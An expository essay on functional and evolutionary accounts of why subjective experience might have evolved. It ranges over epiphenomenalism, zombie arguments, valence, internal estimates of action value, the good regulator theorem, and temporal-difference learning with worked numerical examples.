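# Why Subjective Experience Might Have Evolved: Functional Accounts and Internal Estimates of Action Value

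## The question and the terms it needs

Subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to perceive, feel or imagine something, such as the look of a red berry, the ache of a burn or the picture of a room one is not in. Most researchers now accept that some animals other than humans have it, but they disagree about why it evolved. Several theories start from the fact that every animal has to act without knowing how its action will affect its chances of surviving and reproducing, so it must rely on internal estimates of which action is better. According to these theories, experience arose, or natural selection kept it, because of its part in making, comparing, using or communicating such estimates.

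A mouse that must risk a predator to reach food faces a simple form of this problem. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, trained mice to leave a shelter and cross an arena for drops of a nutritional drink. They let about half the mice eat their fill and kept the rest hungry. The next day they added a mock predator, which charged with noise and movement whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line but could not harm it. The eight sated mice almost stopped collecting food. The nine hungry mice started sooner and collected more than the sated ones.

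Hunger makes the mice accept more danger for food. Kamath and colleagues traced part of the brain circuit behind this choice, using an unfamiliar object in place of the predator. When a mouse backs away from such an object, its brain releases dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and this release seems to act as a threat signal. The signal was smaller on average in hungry mice. When the team triggered the dopamine release artificially, hungry mice explored the object less. When they activated "hunger neurons" in the hypothalamus of sated mice, the signal shrank and the mice explored more.

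In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave rats a choice between a favourite chocolate pellet, which set off a lunging robot when approached, and a plainer pellet, which did not. The rats shifted towards the plainer pellet. Neurons in the amygdala responded mostly to the robot, while neurons in the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the danger, the value of the food and the upcoming choice. These recordings show which signals accompany the choice, but not which ones cause it.

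Neither experiment explains why any of this should be felt. Someone could know every connection in the circuit and still ask whether the mouse feels afraid, and what the feeling adds if it does. Behaviour alone does not settle whether an animal feels anything either. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* has a simple nervous system, yet it too weighs need against risk. *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision* describes very hungry slugs attacking even mildly noxious acidic seawater, and full ones actively avoiding food.

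Researchers have given little attention to the function of consciousness. In November 2025 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B* published a theme issue on it, with contributions from 28 scholars. In their introduction, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the editors Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) attribute the lack of attention partly to a preoccupation with whether science could ever explain the subjective side of experience. They would rather ask what experience does, because researchers can then check which species do it. They also have practical reasons, including the legal protection of animals, the care of unresponsive patients and disputes about artificial intelligence. In *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025) criticize the field for studying brain mechanisms almost exclusively. According to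 *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, none of the major scientific theories treats evolution as a major factor in explaining consciousness.

### What counts as experience

The word "consciousness" covers several things that may well have different functions, and it is easy to mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of another. Wakefulness is a state of arousal of the whole animal. It usually occurs with experience, but a dreaming person has experiences while asleep. An account of why animals sleep and wake would therefore not explain experience.

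Access is harder to keep apart from experience. The philosopher Ned Block coined the term "access consciousness" for the availability of information for reasoning, guiding behaviour and, in humans, report. Most experiments measure access. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys trained to hold down a button whenever they see a face. When researchers present a face to one of a monkey's eyes and a house to the other, the monkey holds the button, lets go and presses again. People in the same set-up say they see the face and the house in turn. The button press shows that information about the face reaches the systems that control the monkey's hand. Concluding that there is something it is like for the monkey to see the face requires a further inference.

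The step from access to experience may be safe, since the two could be aspects of one biological process. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that access builds on experience. If so, signs of access would be good evidence of experience. But this is still a hypothesis, so a theory of why brains make information widely available needs an extra argument to explain why the information is felt.

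Self-awareness, in the demanding sense, means being aware of one's own mental states or having a concept of oneself. A mouse might be in pain without ever thinking that it is in pain. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman relies on this difference between experience and self-awareness in *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020), where he holds that there is good evidence of experience in creatures that show no sign of a sense of self, language or thought about their own thoughts. Other researchers use "self-awareness" for something much more basic, close to the bare capacity to feel. Some disagreements about the function of consciousness are partly disagreements about what consciousness is, as LeDoux (2025) argues in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*.

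### Fitness and valence

Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition: the success to expect of an organism, given its traits and its environment. If fitness were just the number of offspring an organism leaves, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition. A fragile glass may never break, and similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, an organism disposed to have many offspring may, through bad luck, have none.

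The simplest way to put a number on this is to multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results. An animal with an even chance of leaving four offspring or none has an expected two. The average is not always enough, however. Compare a lineage that doubles every year with one that stays level in odd years and triples in even ones. Both average two offspring a year, but over two years the steady lineage grows fourfold and the variable one only threefold. The philosopher Robert Brandon, who used this example, corrected the average with a second term:

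A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

Here A is the expected fitness of organism O in environment E, Qᵢ is a possible number of offspring, P(Qᵢ) is the organism's propensity to leave that many, and f is a correction that depends on the variance σ². Brandon left the form of f open because it differs from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a weakness, since the formula then stands for an indefinite family of measures and defines nothing by itself. The theories of experience need only the core idea of an expectation. No animal could work out the full sum, so Feldman separates the fitness of an action, which nature determines, from its "actionability", the organism's internal estimate of that fitness.

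Valence is the goodness or badness of a state for the organism. Pain has negative valence, and for most animals the taste of sugar has positive valence. Whether valence must be felt is disputed. Mikhalevich (2025), drawing on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, describes two positions in *Consciousness at sea*. On the hedonic view, valence is a felt quality, so anything that has valence has experience. On the representational view, valence is information about value, which a nervous system could hold and use without feeling anything.

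The sea slug shows how much these views can differ. Sea slugs and other gastropods have a circuit that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and drives approach or avoidance accordingly. If the labels are valence and the hedonic view is right, the slug feels something. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce feeling. The same argument could extend to bacteria, which also approach some things and withdraw from others. Calling a state "good for the animal" therefore leaves open whether the animal feels it.

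### What a trait does and why it spread

Biologists use "function" in two senses. A trait's proximate function is what it does in the organism now, such as a heart pumping blood. Its ultimate function is the contribution to fitness that made it spread. For hearts, this was probably better delivery of oxygen and nutrients in animals that lived more than half a billion years ago. *How to Live in the Moment* (de Weerd and Dung, 2025) points out that if experience has an ultimate function, it must also have a proximate one, because natural selection could favour experience for its effects only if it had effects. The reverse does not follow, because a trait can be useful today without having spread for that use.

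In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions, which biologists now apply to traits of every kind. Mechanism (how a trait works) and development (how it arises in an individual) are proximate questions, while function and evolutionary history are ultimate questions, which concern the species and its ancestors. Fitch and colleagues use feathers as an example of a trait for which all four have reasonably full answers.

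| Tinbergen's question | Feathers | Subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Asymmetry and curvature help a flight feather produce lift and avoid turbulence | Which processes in the brain does it depend on? |
| Development | How a feather grows in a young bird | When in an individual's life does it begin? |
| Function | Warmth, display and flight, in different feathers and at different times | What did it do for the animals that had it? |
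| Evolutionary history | Dinosaurs had feathers before powered flight; ostriches and penguins kept them after losing it | Which species have it, and how often did it arise? |

The answers constrain one another. If experience required the neocortex, which only mammals have, then birds and fishes would lack it, and it could not have evolved to solve a problem that early fishes faced. If it depends on the brainstem, whose basic plan all vertebrates share, that explanation remains possible.

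Feathers also illustrate the different ways a trait can arise. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness, as feathers may first have done by keeping animals warm. An exaptation arose for one reason, or for none, and later took on a new use. If feathers began as insulation, they are an exaptation for flight, although selection has since reshaped them for flying. A by-product spread only because it came along with another trait that selection favoured. Mikhalevich asks the reader to suppose that, through some quirk of development, all feathers were blue. Every wing would then be blue, but the colour would have nothing to do with why wings evolved, since a wing of another colour would fly just as well.

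The same test applies to experience. Even if every animal with valence also had feelings, that would not make feeling an adaptation, because it might be a by-product that accompanies valence as blueness accompanies the wing. One would have to show that valence does its job less well without feeling. Failing to think of a function does not establish that feeling is a by-product either. As Mikhalevich stresses, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, a by-product explanation must identify which trait selection favoured and how development ties the other trait to it. That can take more evidence than a claim of adaptation.

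### When selection keeps a trait

A trait is stable when selection maintains it, meaning that organisms with the trait do at least as well, counting its drawbacks, as variants without it. In the simplest case, the trait raises an organism's fitness by b and lowers it by c, and selection favours the trait if b is greater than c.

That is not quite enough, because what a mutant gains or loses can depend on what everyone around it is doing. In a flock where every bird gives alarm calls, each bird might gain 5 units of fitness from the others' calls and lose 2 by calling, which leaves it 3 units better off than a bird in a silent flock. A silent mutant in the calling flock still hears the others, so it gains 5 and loses nothing. It leaves more descendants than the callers do, and calling declines even though every caller gained more than it lost. So a second condition is necessary, which is that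 a rare mutant without the trait must not do better when nearly all members of the population have it. This condition matters most for theories in which the benefit of experience comes through the behaviour of others.

For experience, the difficulty is choosing the right mutant for comparison. Fitch and colleagues say that conscious processing has to work better, on average and in the long run, than unconscious variants of the same type of processing. A mouse that consciously weighs hunger against danger therefore has to be compared with a mouse that does the same weighing but feels nothing, rather than with one that doesn't weigh them at all. If the unfeeling mouse could arise and did equally well, b would be zero. Some philosophers argue that experience never makes any difference to behaviour. If no mutation could remove the feeling without ruining the weighing, selection would preserve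 both together, and the feeling might still be a by-product.

The amount of resources that experience requires is just as uncertain. Biologists usually suspect that a complex trait requiring many resources does something useful, since selection would otherwise tend to remove it. Mikhalevich replies that nobody yet has independent evidence that experience is complex or requires many resources. If it requires none, it could persist without any benefit.

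A trait that clearly passes both tests may still have first evolved for another reason. Flight helps explain why selection maintains a swallow's wing feathers, but not why feathers first evolved, because the first feathered animals did not fly. *The function(s) of consciousness* (Lacalli, 2024) makes a similar distinction for experience. Once experience existed, it may have widened the range of things animals could do and let them change inborn behaviour within a lifetime, but neither benefit identifies what experience first did. Lacalli suggests a narrow original function, which was to make the control of motivation more responsive, through memory, to what the individual had lived through.

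Evidence about maintenance is also easier to get than evidence about origin. Researchers can compare what living people and animals do with and without awareness of a stimulus, and de Weerd and Dung argue that claims about the evolution of experience must rest mainly on evidence of this kind. Experience leaves no trace like the fossils of feathered animals that could not fly, so researchers have to infer its origin from animals alive today.

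## Whether natural selection can act on experience

Natural selection could have favoured experience only if experience makes a difference to an animal's body or behaviour. A long-standing argument concludes that it makes none. It has four premises:

1. Natural selection acts on a trait only through the trait's effects on the body or on behaviour.
2. Neural activity, with the rest of the body's physical workings, is sufficient to cause everything an animal does.
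3. When an event has a sufficient cause, nothing separate from that cause contributes to it.
4. Experience is something separate from neural activity and the body's other physical workings.

If all four are true, experience contributes nothing to what an animal does, and selection has nothing to act on.

Natural selection depends on outcomes. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, imagine two brains that compute the same foraging strategy in different ways. Unless one computation has another disadvantage, such as using more energy, neither animal will leave more descendants than the other. The claim that neural activity is sufficient to cause action comes from ordinary physiology. Muscles contract when nerve impulses reach them, the impulses come from other neurons or from sense organs, and nothing in biology suggests that this chain has a gap for a feeling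 to fill. It would be strange if feelings were a second sufficient cause of every animal's every action, in the way that several bullets from a firing squad can each be enough to kill. Even if they were, the actions would have happened without them.

Gutfreund (2018), in *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, asks why an antelope running from a lion should feel terror, when its nerves and muscles account for how it runs. Wings are a tool for flying, and nobody can explain a bird's flight without mentioning them. Fear is harder to describe as a tool for escaping, because a full account of the antelope's nervous system would explain the running without mentioning fear. Gutfreund raises the same objection to the idea that experience is useful in itself, as flight is. He concludes that strong claims about how experience evolved are premature until someone explains how brains produce it.

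Those who accept all four premises are epiphenomenalists, who hold that brain events cause experiences but that experiences have no physical effects. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who defended this view in 1874, compared experience to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does nothing to move the train. An epiphenomenalist can still believe that experience evolved as a by-product of something useful.

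Many people find it absurd that pain could have no effect on behavior, since it plainly makes us pull away from hot things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives the usual reply that regular succession does not prove causation. A falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it, and one neural event might similarly cause both the pain and the withdrawal. People who touch a hot stove pull their hand back before they feel the pain, so withdrawal can happen without pain, but a fast reflex is also where one would least expect a feeling to matter.

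### What zombies show

Much of the support for the premise that experience is separate from neural activity comes from a thought experiment about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like conscious people but feel nothing. A zombie that burns its hand pulls away and may even cry out that it hurts. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that, because we can imagine such a creature, explaining what a brain does is not enough to explain experience. If zombies would behave just as we do, feeling seems to add nothing to survival.

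Fitch and colleagues argue that if feeling has a function that nothing else performs, a zombie could not perform it and so would not behave like us after all. It might pull its hand off a hot stove but, without the pain, never learn to avoid the stove. But a defender of zombies can attribute the learning to the neural activity that accompanies pain. Refuting this would mean showing that the learning requires the feeling as well as the neural activity, which an experiment that removes both at once cannot do.

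It also matters which kind of zombie is meant. Chalmers's zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person, but without experience. Every mutation is a physical change, so no mutation could have produced one, and conscious animals never had to compete with one. The relevant zombie for evolution is an unconscious animal that has a different brain but does everything useful a conscious animal does. Whether such an animal could have evolved is a biological question that can't be settled by imagining one.

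Robinson, Maley and Piccinini distinguish two claims that someone who thinks experience has a function might make. The strong claim is that nothing could do certain mental work without experience. They find this hard to believe, given how much mental work people do unconsciously and how much machines can do. The weaker claim is that animals of the kind that evolved on Earth need experience for this work, even if a machine would not. They compare this with DNA. Something else might have carried hereditary information, but the organisms that actually evolved cannot do without DNA. An evolutionary explanation requires only the weaker claim, which a machine that plans without feeling would not refute. The weaker claim still needs evidence, however, and the success of unfeeling machines raises the question of why animals came to rely on experience.

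### Why food feels good and burns feel bad

The psychologist William James thought that the pattern of our feelings was evidence against Huxley. William Robinson (2014) sets out the reasoning in *James's Evolutionary Argument*. What benefits us is mostly pleasant, such as eating when hungry and resting when tired, and what harms us is mostly unpleasant, such as starvation, burns and suffocation. Natural selection explains this match if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, nothing would explain the match, so it is a reason to believe that they do have an effect. James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure many people take in getting drunk, but he set them aside as neither vital nor universal.

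Epiphenomenalists reply that useless traits can evolve as by-products. The philosopher Frank Jackson, who defended the view in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), gave the example of polar bears' coats (summarized in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout). Selection favoured warm coats, which happened to be heavy, but it did not favour heaviness.

This is a good answer to the philosopher Karl Popper's simpler argument that a useless mind could not have evolved, but it does not explain the match that James noticed. Warm coats are heavy because thick fur weighs more than thin fur. Nobody has found a comparable reason why the neural activity that makes an animal avoid something should feel bad. If feelings do nothing, that activity could have felt delightful and the animal would still have avoided the thing.

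Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, adds that James knew about by-products and had ways of recognizing them. James thought the extreme fear of heights was one, because it varies enormously from person to person and does more harm than good. By contrast, practically everyone finds breaking a leg worse than pulling out a hair, and thirst, a sprained ankle and a lack of salt each cause a distinctive discomfort or craving that suits the problem. Biologists treat such complexity and precision as signs of selection even when they do not know what a trait does. For example, they suspected that the pecten, an intricate structure in birds' eyes, had a function long before they had a good idea of what it was.

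Klein's argument is weaker than it seems, because pain could match injury closely without selection ever having acted on pain. Suppose that selection adjusted the brain's damage signals so that worse injuries produce stronger signals, and that stronger signals come with stronger feelings. Pain would then match injury closely, just as a shadow matches a complicated outline without having been selected. A regular link of this kind could explain much of the precision, but not why damage signals come with bad feelings instead of good ones.

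Another epiphenomenalist reply, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is meant to explain this. Sensory systems distinguish one stimulus from another, while a reward system makes an animal repeat or stop what it is doing. Selection would favour brains in which the two work together, so that water activates the reward system of a thirsty animal. According to this reply, "pleasure" refers to whatever the reward system's activity causes in consciousness, so useful things will generally be pleasant. But this makes useful things pleasant largely by definition. If the reward system had always caused the feeling we call agony, we would have to call that feeling pleasure, and James wanted to know why reward does not feel like that.

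Epiphenomenalists have a better reply, which is that their opponents face the same problem. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* describes "pain-pleasure inverts", imaginary creatures whose feelings are the reverse of ours. Eating hurts them, but pain makes them pursue what causes it, so they eat and reproduce as successfully as we do. Selection can explain why the feeling that accompanies food makes an animal seek food, but not why that feeling is pleasant. James took it for granted that pleasure attracts and pain repels. William Robinson agrees that this objection weakens the argument as support for any particular rival to epiphenomenalism. He still finds the argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or cast doubt on everyone else's explanation.

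In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch tries to justify what James took for granted. She proposes that pain makes a creature try to avoid it simply because of how it feels. Suppose Maya has never been able to feel pain and does not know how it affects people. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know immediately from this one experience that anyone who felt it would try to make it stop unless they had some other motive. If that is right, inverts are impossible, and selection can explain why nails hurt and food does not.

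People with pain asymbolia seem to be a counterexample, since they feel pain but it does not bother them. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant part of ordinary pain. Wright (2024) argues that the proposal works only if the self has causal powers too. A more basic worry is that the case of Maya relies on the intuitions of people who have avoided pain all their lives and may be reporting a habit of thought. Mørch doubts this, because the same people can easily imagine pain followed by something other than avoidance once they stop assuming that the feeling itself is the cause. So James's argument is strong if bad feelings repel by their nature, but without that assumption the match is as puzzling for James's side as for Huxley's.

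If pain has no effects, as epiphenomenalism holds, then it also never causes anyone to say "I am in pain". People would apparently say so whether or not they felt any, so their reports would not be evidence of experience. Epiphenomenalists answer that a report can convey knowledge of a pain even if the pain did not cause it, provided that the report would not have occurred without the pain. This would be so if one neural event caused both, just as a drop in air pressure makes a falling barometer good evidence of a coming storm. But we can check barometers against storms, whereas if feelings have no effects, nobody can check whether neural events come with feelings, since every memory and report would be the same if they did not.

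### If experience is a neural state

Many philosophers reject the premise that experience is separate from neural activity. In the simplest version of this reply, a pain is a neural state, just as water is H₂O. If the neural state makes an animal withdraw, so does the pain, because they are the same thing. Natural selection can then act on the pain through its effect on behavior.

In a looser version, the neural activity realises the experience. The experience is a higher-level state, perhaps one that consists in playing a certain role between the senses and behaviour, which different kinds of brain could play in different ways. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini note that the old problem may return here. If the higher-level state is distinct from the underlying physical activity, and that activity is sufficient for behaviour, the higher-level state seems to play no part in causing behaviour.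 However, the same reasoning would imply that hearts do not pump blood, because the activity of their molecules is sufficient to move it. Biologists readily accept that selection favoured pumping, so this objection probably proves too much.

Gutfreund rejects the identity reply for a different reason. He argues that only an animal's actions and the neural processes behind them matter to evolution, and that it is irrelevant whether one can also describe some of these processes as experiences. This goes too far, because someone who explains why animals seek water without mentioning hydrogen has still explained why they seek H₂O. Likewise, if the antelope's fear is a neural state that helped it escape, then fear helped it escape, whichever description a biologist uses. But Gutfreund is right that the neural description would explain the escape by itself, and that it would not explain why the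 state feels like anything.

Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, often answer that an identity needs no explanation, just as it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Critics such as Chalmers and William Robinson reply that the identity of a feeling with a neural state is puzzling in a way that other identities are not. Once we know how H₂O molecules behave, we can see why a large number of them would flow and freeze. But knowing everything about how a group of neurons behaves does not seem to show us why its activity would hurt. Some physicalists argue that this puzzlement comes from the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences. If they are right, there may be no further fact to discover about why the state is felt. Otherwise, the identity would allow experience to have effects but leave its existence unexplained.

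The identity reply also does not show that experience is an adaptation. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini point out that the pinkish-grey colour of the human cortex has physical effects, since it reflects light in a certain way, but selection did not favour it. The neural states that are experiences could likewise have effects without having spread because of those effects.

These authors think that experience may well be a by-product of another trait, or may well have spread by chance, as they believe blood types did. If it spread by chance, some people might lack it. They suggest three signs that a trait is a by-product: it is not so harmful that selection would have eliminated it, it has no obvious benefit that selection could plausibly have favoured, and there is at least a hypothesis about which other trait it accompanies. They suggest that experience may accompany the complex organization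 of the brain.

The lack of an obvious benefit is weak evidence, as one of their own examples shows. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run towards the inside of the eye and leave through a hole in the retina, which creates the blind spot. Scientists long thought this wiring was an unfortunate accident, but the more recent consensus is that it allows enough light to reach a class of cells that help control the pupils and the body clock. The blind spot is still a by-product, but the wiring that causes it has a use. "Complex organization" is also too vague to show how brain development ties feeling to anything useful.

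### Whether valence and feeling are one trait

Many theories start from the usefulness of valence, which might let an animal compare very different needs. Mikhalevich argues that selection for valence would make experience an adaptation only if experience and valence belong to the same trait. Otherwise, experience appears to be a by-product of that selection.

Biologists have no agreed way of deciding what belongs to a single trait. An animal's body is continuous, and the boundaries we draw in it may reflect what we happen to notice. Some biologists choose boundaries to suit their research. They group features by common descent to reconstruct ancestry, or group similar features that arose separately to study repeated patterns in evolution. Others hold that features belong to one trait if selection favoured them for the same function. On this "selectionist" approach, which Mikhalevich adopts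 for the sake of argument, the bones and feathers of a wing form one trait because both contribute to flight. A definition based on anatomy can be too narrow. If we defined flight by bird anatomy, we would have to say that bats and bees do not fly. Similarly, if we defined experience by the anatomy of the human brain, we would exclude other animals before looking at them.

On the hedonic view, every animal with valence has feelings, but those feelings might contribute nothing to what valence does, just as a wing's blue colour would contribute nothing to flight. On the representational view, valence can exist without being felt, which leaves more possibilities. If valence causes feeling, feeling looks like a by-product. If one brain mechanism produces both, feeling could be a by-product, or it could have acquired a use later. If valence and feeling contribute separately to decisions, and selection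 favoured both for that reason, they are parts of one trait, and experience is an adaptation.

Evidence from people does not yet show which of these possibilities is correct. Moods and emotions often influence people's judgement without their realizing it, which suggests that valence can have effects without being felt. But people can also have a feeling without recognizing it. A man may, for example, be irritable all morning and notice only when a colleague mentions it.

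The selectionist approach cannot settle the matter on its own either. Deciding whether feeling and valence form one trait requires already knowing whether selection favoured feeling for the functions that valence serves, which is the original question. Mikhalevich's argument does show that a theory that relies on valence must also explain what feeling contributes.

Evidence that experience itself uses energy or other resources would suggest that it does something useful, but nobody has such evidence yet. A brain would need energy to weigh hunger against danger whether or not it felt either, so researchers would have to measure what feeling adds. They would need to compare two brains that do the same processing, only one of which feels anything, and nobody knows how to find such a pair.

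Even if experience were proven to be harmful in some way, that would not show that it is also useful. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini imagine a species with useful horns whose bright white colour attracts predators. If the animals can grow horns only in white, the colour will persist as long as the horns help more than the colour harms.

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) that experience is probably an adaptation, because combining information from several senses requires a complex system, and such systems rarely arise without selection. But an unconscious system might combine this information, and the unified experience might merely accompany the result. Mikhalevich suspects that people assume experience is complex partly because they value their own so highly.

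An account of why experience evolved has to establish, among other things, whether the same processing without feeling would have done the work it assigns to experience just as well. Some epileptic seizures show how hard this is. During a complex partial seizure, a person may go on driving or playing the piano, apparently without experience, but seems unable to make important decisions or new plans. This could be because planning needs experience, or because the seizure disables both.

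The other question is whether the account explains how experience arose or only why it persisted. Mikhalevich describes a possibility in which feeling first appeared because brain development happened to link it to valence, and only later became useful for complex decisions.

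## How animals estimate the value of an action

No animal can calculate how much an action will raise its fitness, and Feldman points out that scientists cannot either, because fitness depends on the future. Whether a mouse gains by crossing a field tonight depends on where the owl will be, how cold the winter will get and how many other mice are after the same seeds. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) explains that to know its true fitness, an organism would need to accurately simulate itself, its environment and its interactions with other organisms, which are also evolving. Real organisms instead rely on evolved rules of thumb based on things they can detect, such as a lack of nutrients or a nearby danger.

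### From the amoeba to planning

Feldman uses the term "actionability" for an organism's estimate of the expected fitness of its possible actions. The concept extends an idea from the psychologist James Gibson, who proposed that animals perceive things in terms of what they can do with them. To a bird, a branch is something to perch on. Actionability adds how likely the action is to succeed and how much it is worth, so perching on the same branch has a low value when a cat is sitting beneath it.

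According to Feldman, every living thing has some mechanism for estimating the value of an action. In an amoeba, a single cell without neurons, actionability amounts to starting an immediate reaction, such as surrounding and digesting a smaller organism it meets. The amoeba's chemistry contains an estimate only in the sense that cells that reacted this way in the past tended to do better, and nothing in the cell has to represent a probability. Human reflexes are similar.

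Even an amoeba reacts differently to touches caused by its own movement than to other touches. Animals with nervous systems can make this distinction using "corollary discharge", an internal signal that carries information about the animal's own actions to sensory areas. A bat can interpret an echo only if its brain has a record of the call that produced it. Many animals also estimate things they cannot sense directly. The light reaching the eye from a berry changes between noon and dusk, but many animals, including some insects, can still respond to the colour of its surface.

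Mammals can explore and plan when estimating the value of an action. Feldman sees strong evidence that they run internal simulations and suspects that these simulations are connected with experience. He also thinks the estimate should cover long-term and social goals, since these affect reproduction too. For example, an ape that steals food from an ally gains a meal but may lose help in a later fight.

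Actionability therefore describes a function that very different mechanisms can perform. This makes it useful for comparing species, but it also means that actionability alone cannot explain experience unless amoebas have experience too. Feldman does not want to conclude that they do, and he objects even to the trend of describing insects and octopuses as conscious. If he is right, experience must involve some particular way of making the estimate.

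### What the good regulator theorem shows

Feldman supports the idea that animals need internal models by citing a theorem that any good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), which proves a narrower claim than its title states.

They consider a regulator whose response R, together with the state S of the rest of the system, determines an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird and the gun, R covers the relevant events in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

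H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and higher when many outcomes are about equally likely.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways, which lead to different outcomes. By using one response more often and the other less, it could make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which means it was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one of them can be removed without changing the results. So the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state, or R = h(S), where h is a rule that assigns responses to states. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

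This is a very weak sense of "model". The rule "heat when cold, stop when warm" qualifies, although it contains nothing about how a room loses heat. Mathematicians usually object that the claim is false if modelling means reconstructing a system's variables and structure, and *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth making this objection. Conant and Ashby say that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. For example, an animal that chose at random between two equally good escape routes would be an optimal regulator but not a model. Low entropy also does not require good outcomes, since the outcomes for a mouse that always got caught would have zero entropy.

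Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove, in a different theorem, that if an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones to the same agent. Neither theorem shows that a successful animal must be able to imagine its surroundings, so experiments are needed to find out whether rats or monkeys do.

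### Weighing possible outcomes

When an action could turn out in several ways, the standard estimate of its value is an average weighted by probability, like the one for expected offspring. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) writes this as:

V(u) = Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(u)

Here u is an action, pᵢ is the probability the animal assigns to state i of the world, and Vᵢ(u) is how much the action would contribute to reproduction in that state. The best action has the highest V(u).

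Suppose a mouse can either leave its shelter to feed or stay hidden. In this example, with invented numbers, a mouse that leaves has a 0.6 chance of feeding successfully, worth +5, and a 0.05 chance of meeting a predator, worth −40. Otherwise nothing happens, which is worth 0. Hiding is worth +0.5.

Feeding: (0.6 × 5) + (0.05 × −40) = 3 − 2 = +1

The mouse should feed. If the risk from predators rises to 0.10, the sum changes:

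Feeding: (0.6 × 5) + (0.10 × −40) = 3 − 4 = −1

Now the mouse should hide, although it is still six times as likely to find food as to meet a predator. The better choice switches from feeding to hiding at a risk of 0.0625. But if the mouse is so hungry that food is worth +8, feeding at the higher risk is worth 4.8 − 4 = +0.8, which is again better than hiding. The experiment with hungry and sated mice found this pattern.

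*The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) shows that no decision rule gives a higher average value than choosing the action with the highest expected value given what the animal senses. The animal does not have to calculate expected values, as long as it chooses as if it had. The units do not matter either, because the same action would still have the highest estimate if the brain doubled all its estimates or expressed them as firing rates.

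### Learning from errors in prediction

Some values are inborn, but animals learn many others. If food regularly follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and the same food follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this "blocking". The rat already expected food after the light, so blocking suggests that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they predicted.

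In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into a method called temporal-difference learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used it to interpret recordings from monkeys' brains. The method estimates the total reward to come, counting later rewards for less:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

V(t) is the value at time t, r(t) is the reward received at that time, and E stands for the expected, or average, amount. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and lower values make delayed rewards count less.

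An animal can't wait for all its future rewards before correcting an estimate. But it can compare one estimate with the next, just as a driver who expects a half-hour trip can revise that estimate on meeting a traffic jam after five minutes. The temporal-difference error, δ, measures the change:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

V̂(t) is the animal's current estimate of V(t), and V̂(t+1) is its estimate one step later. If things turn out better than expected, δ is positive and the earlier estimate goes up. If they turn out worse, it goes down. In the simplest version:

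new V̂(t) = old V̂(t) + αδ(t)

The learning rate α determines how much of the error the animal corrects at once.

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and that juice worth 10 arrives at the end of the next time step. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. For simplicity, the period before the light keeps a value of 0, and so does the period after the juice. The first three trials go like this:

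| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light appears | Error when the juice arrives | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.9 × 7.5 − 0 = 6.75 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 8.75 |

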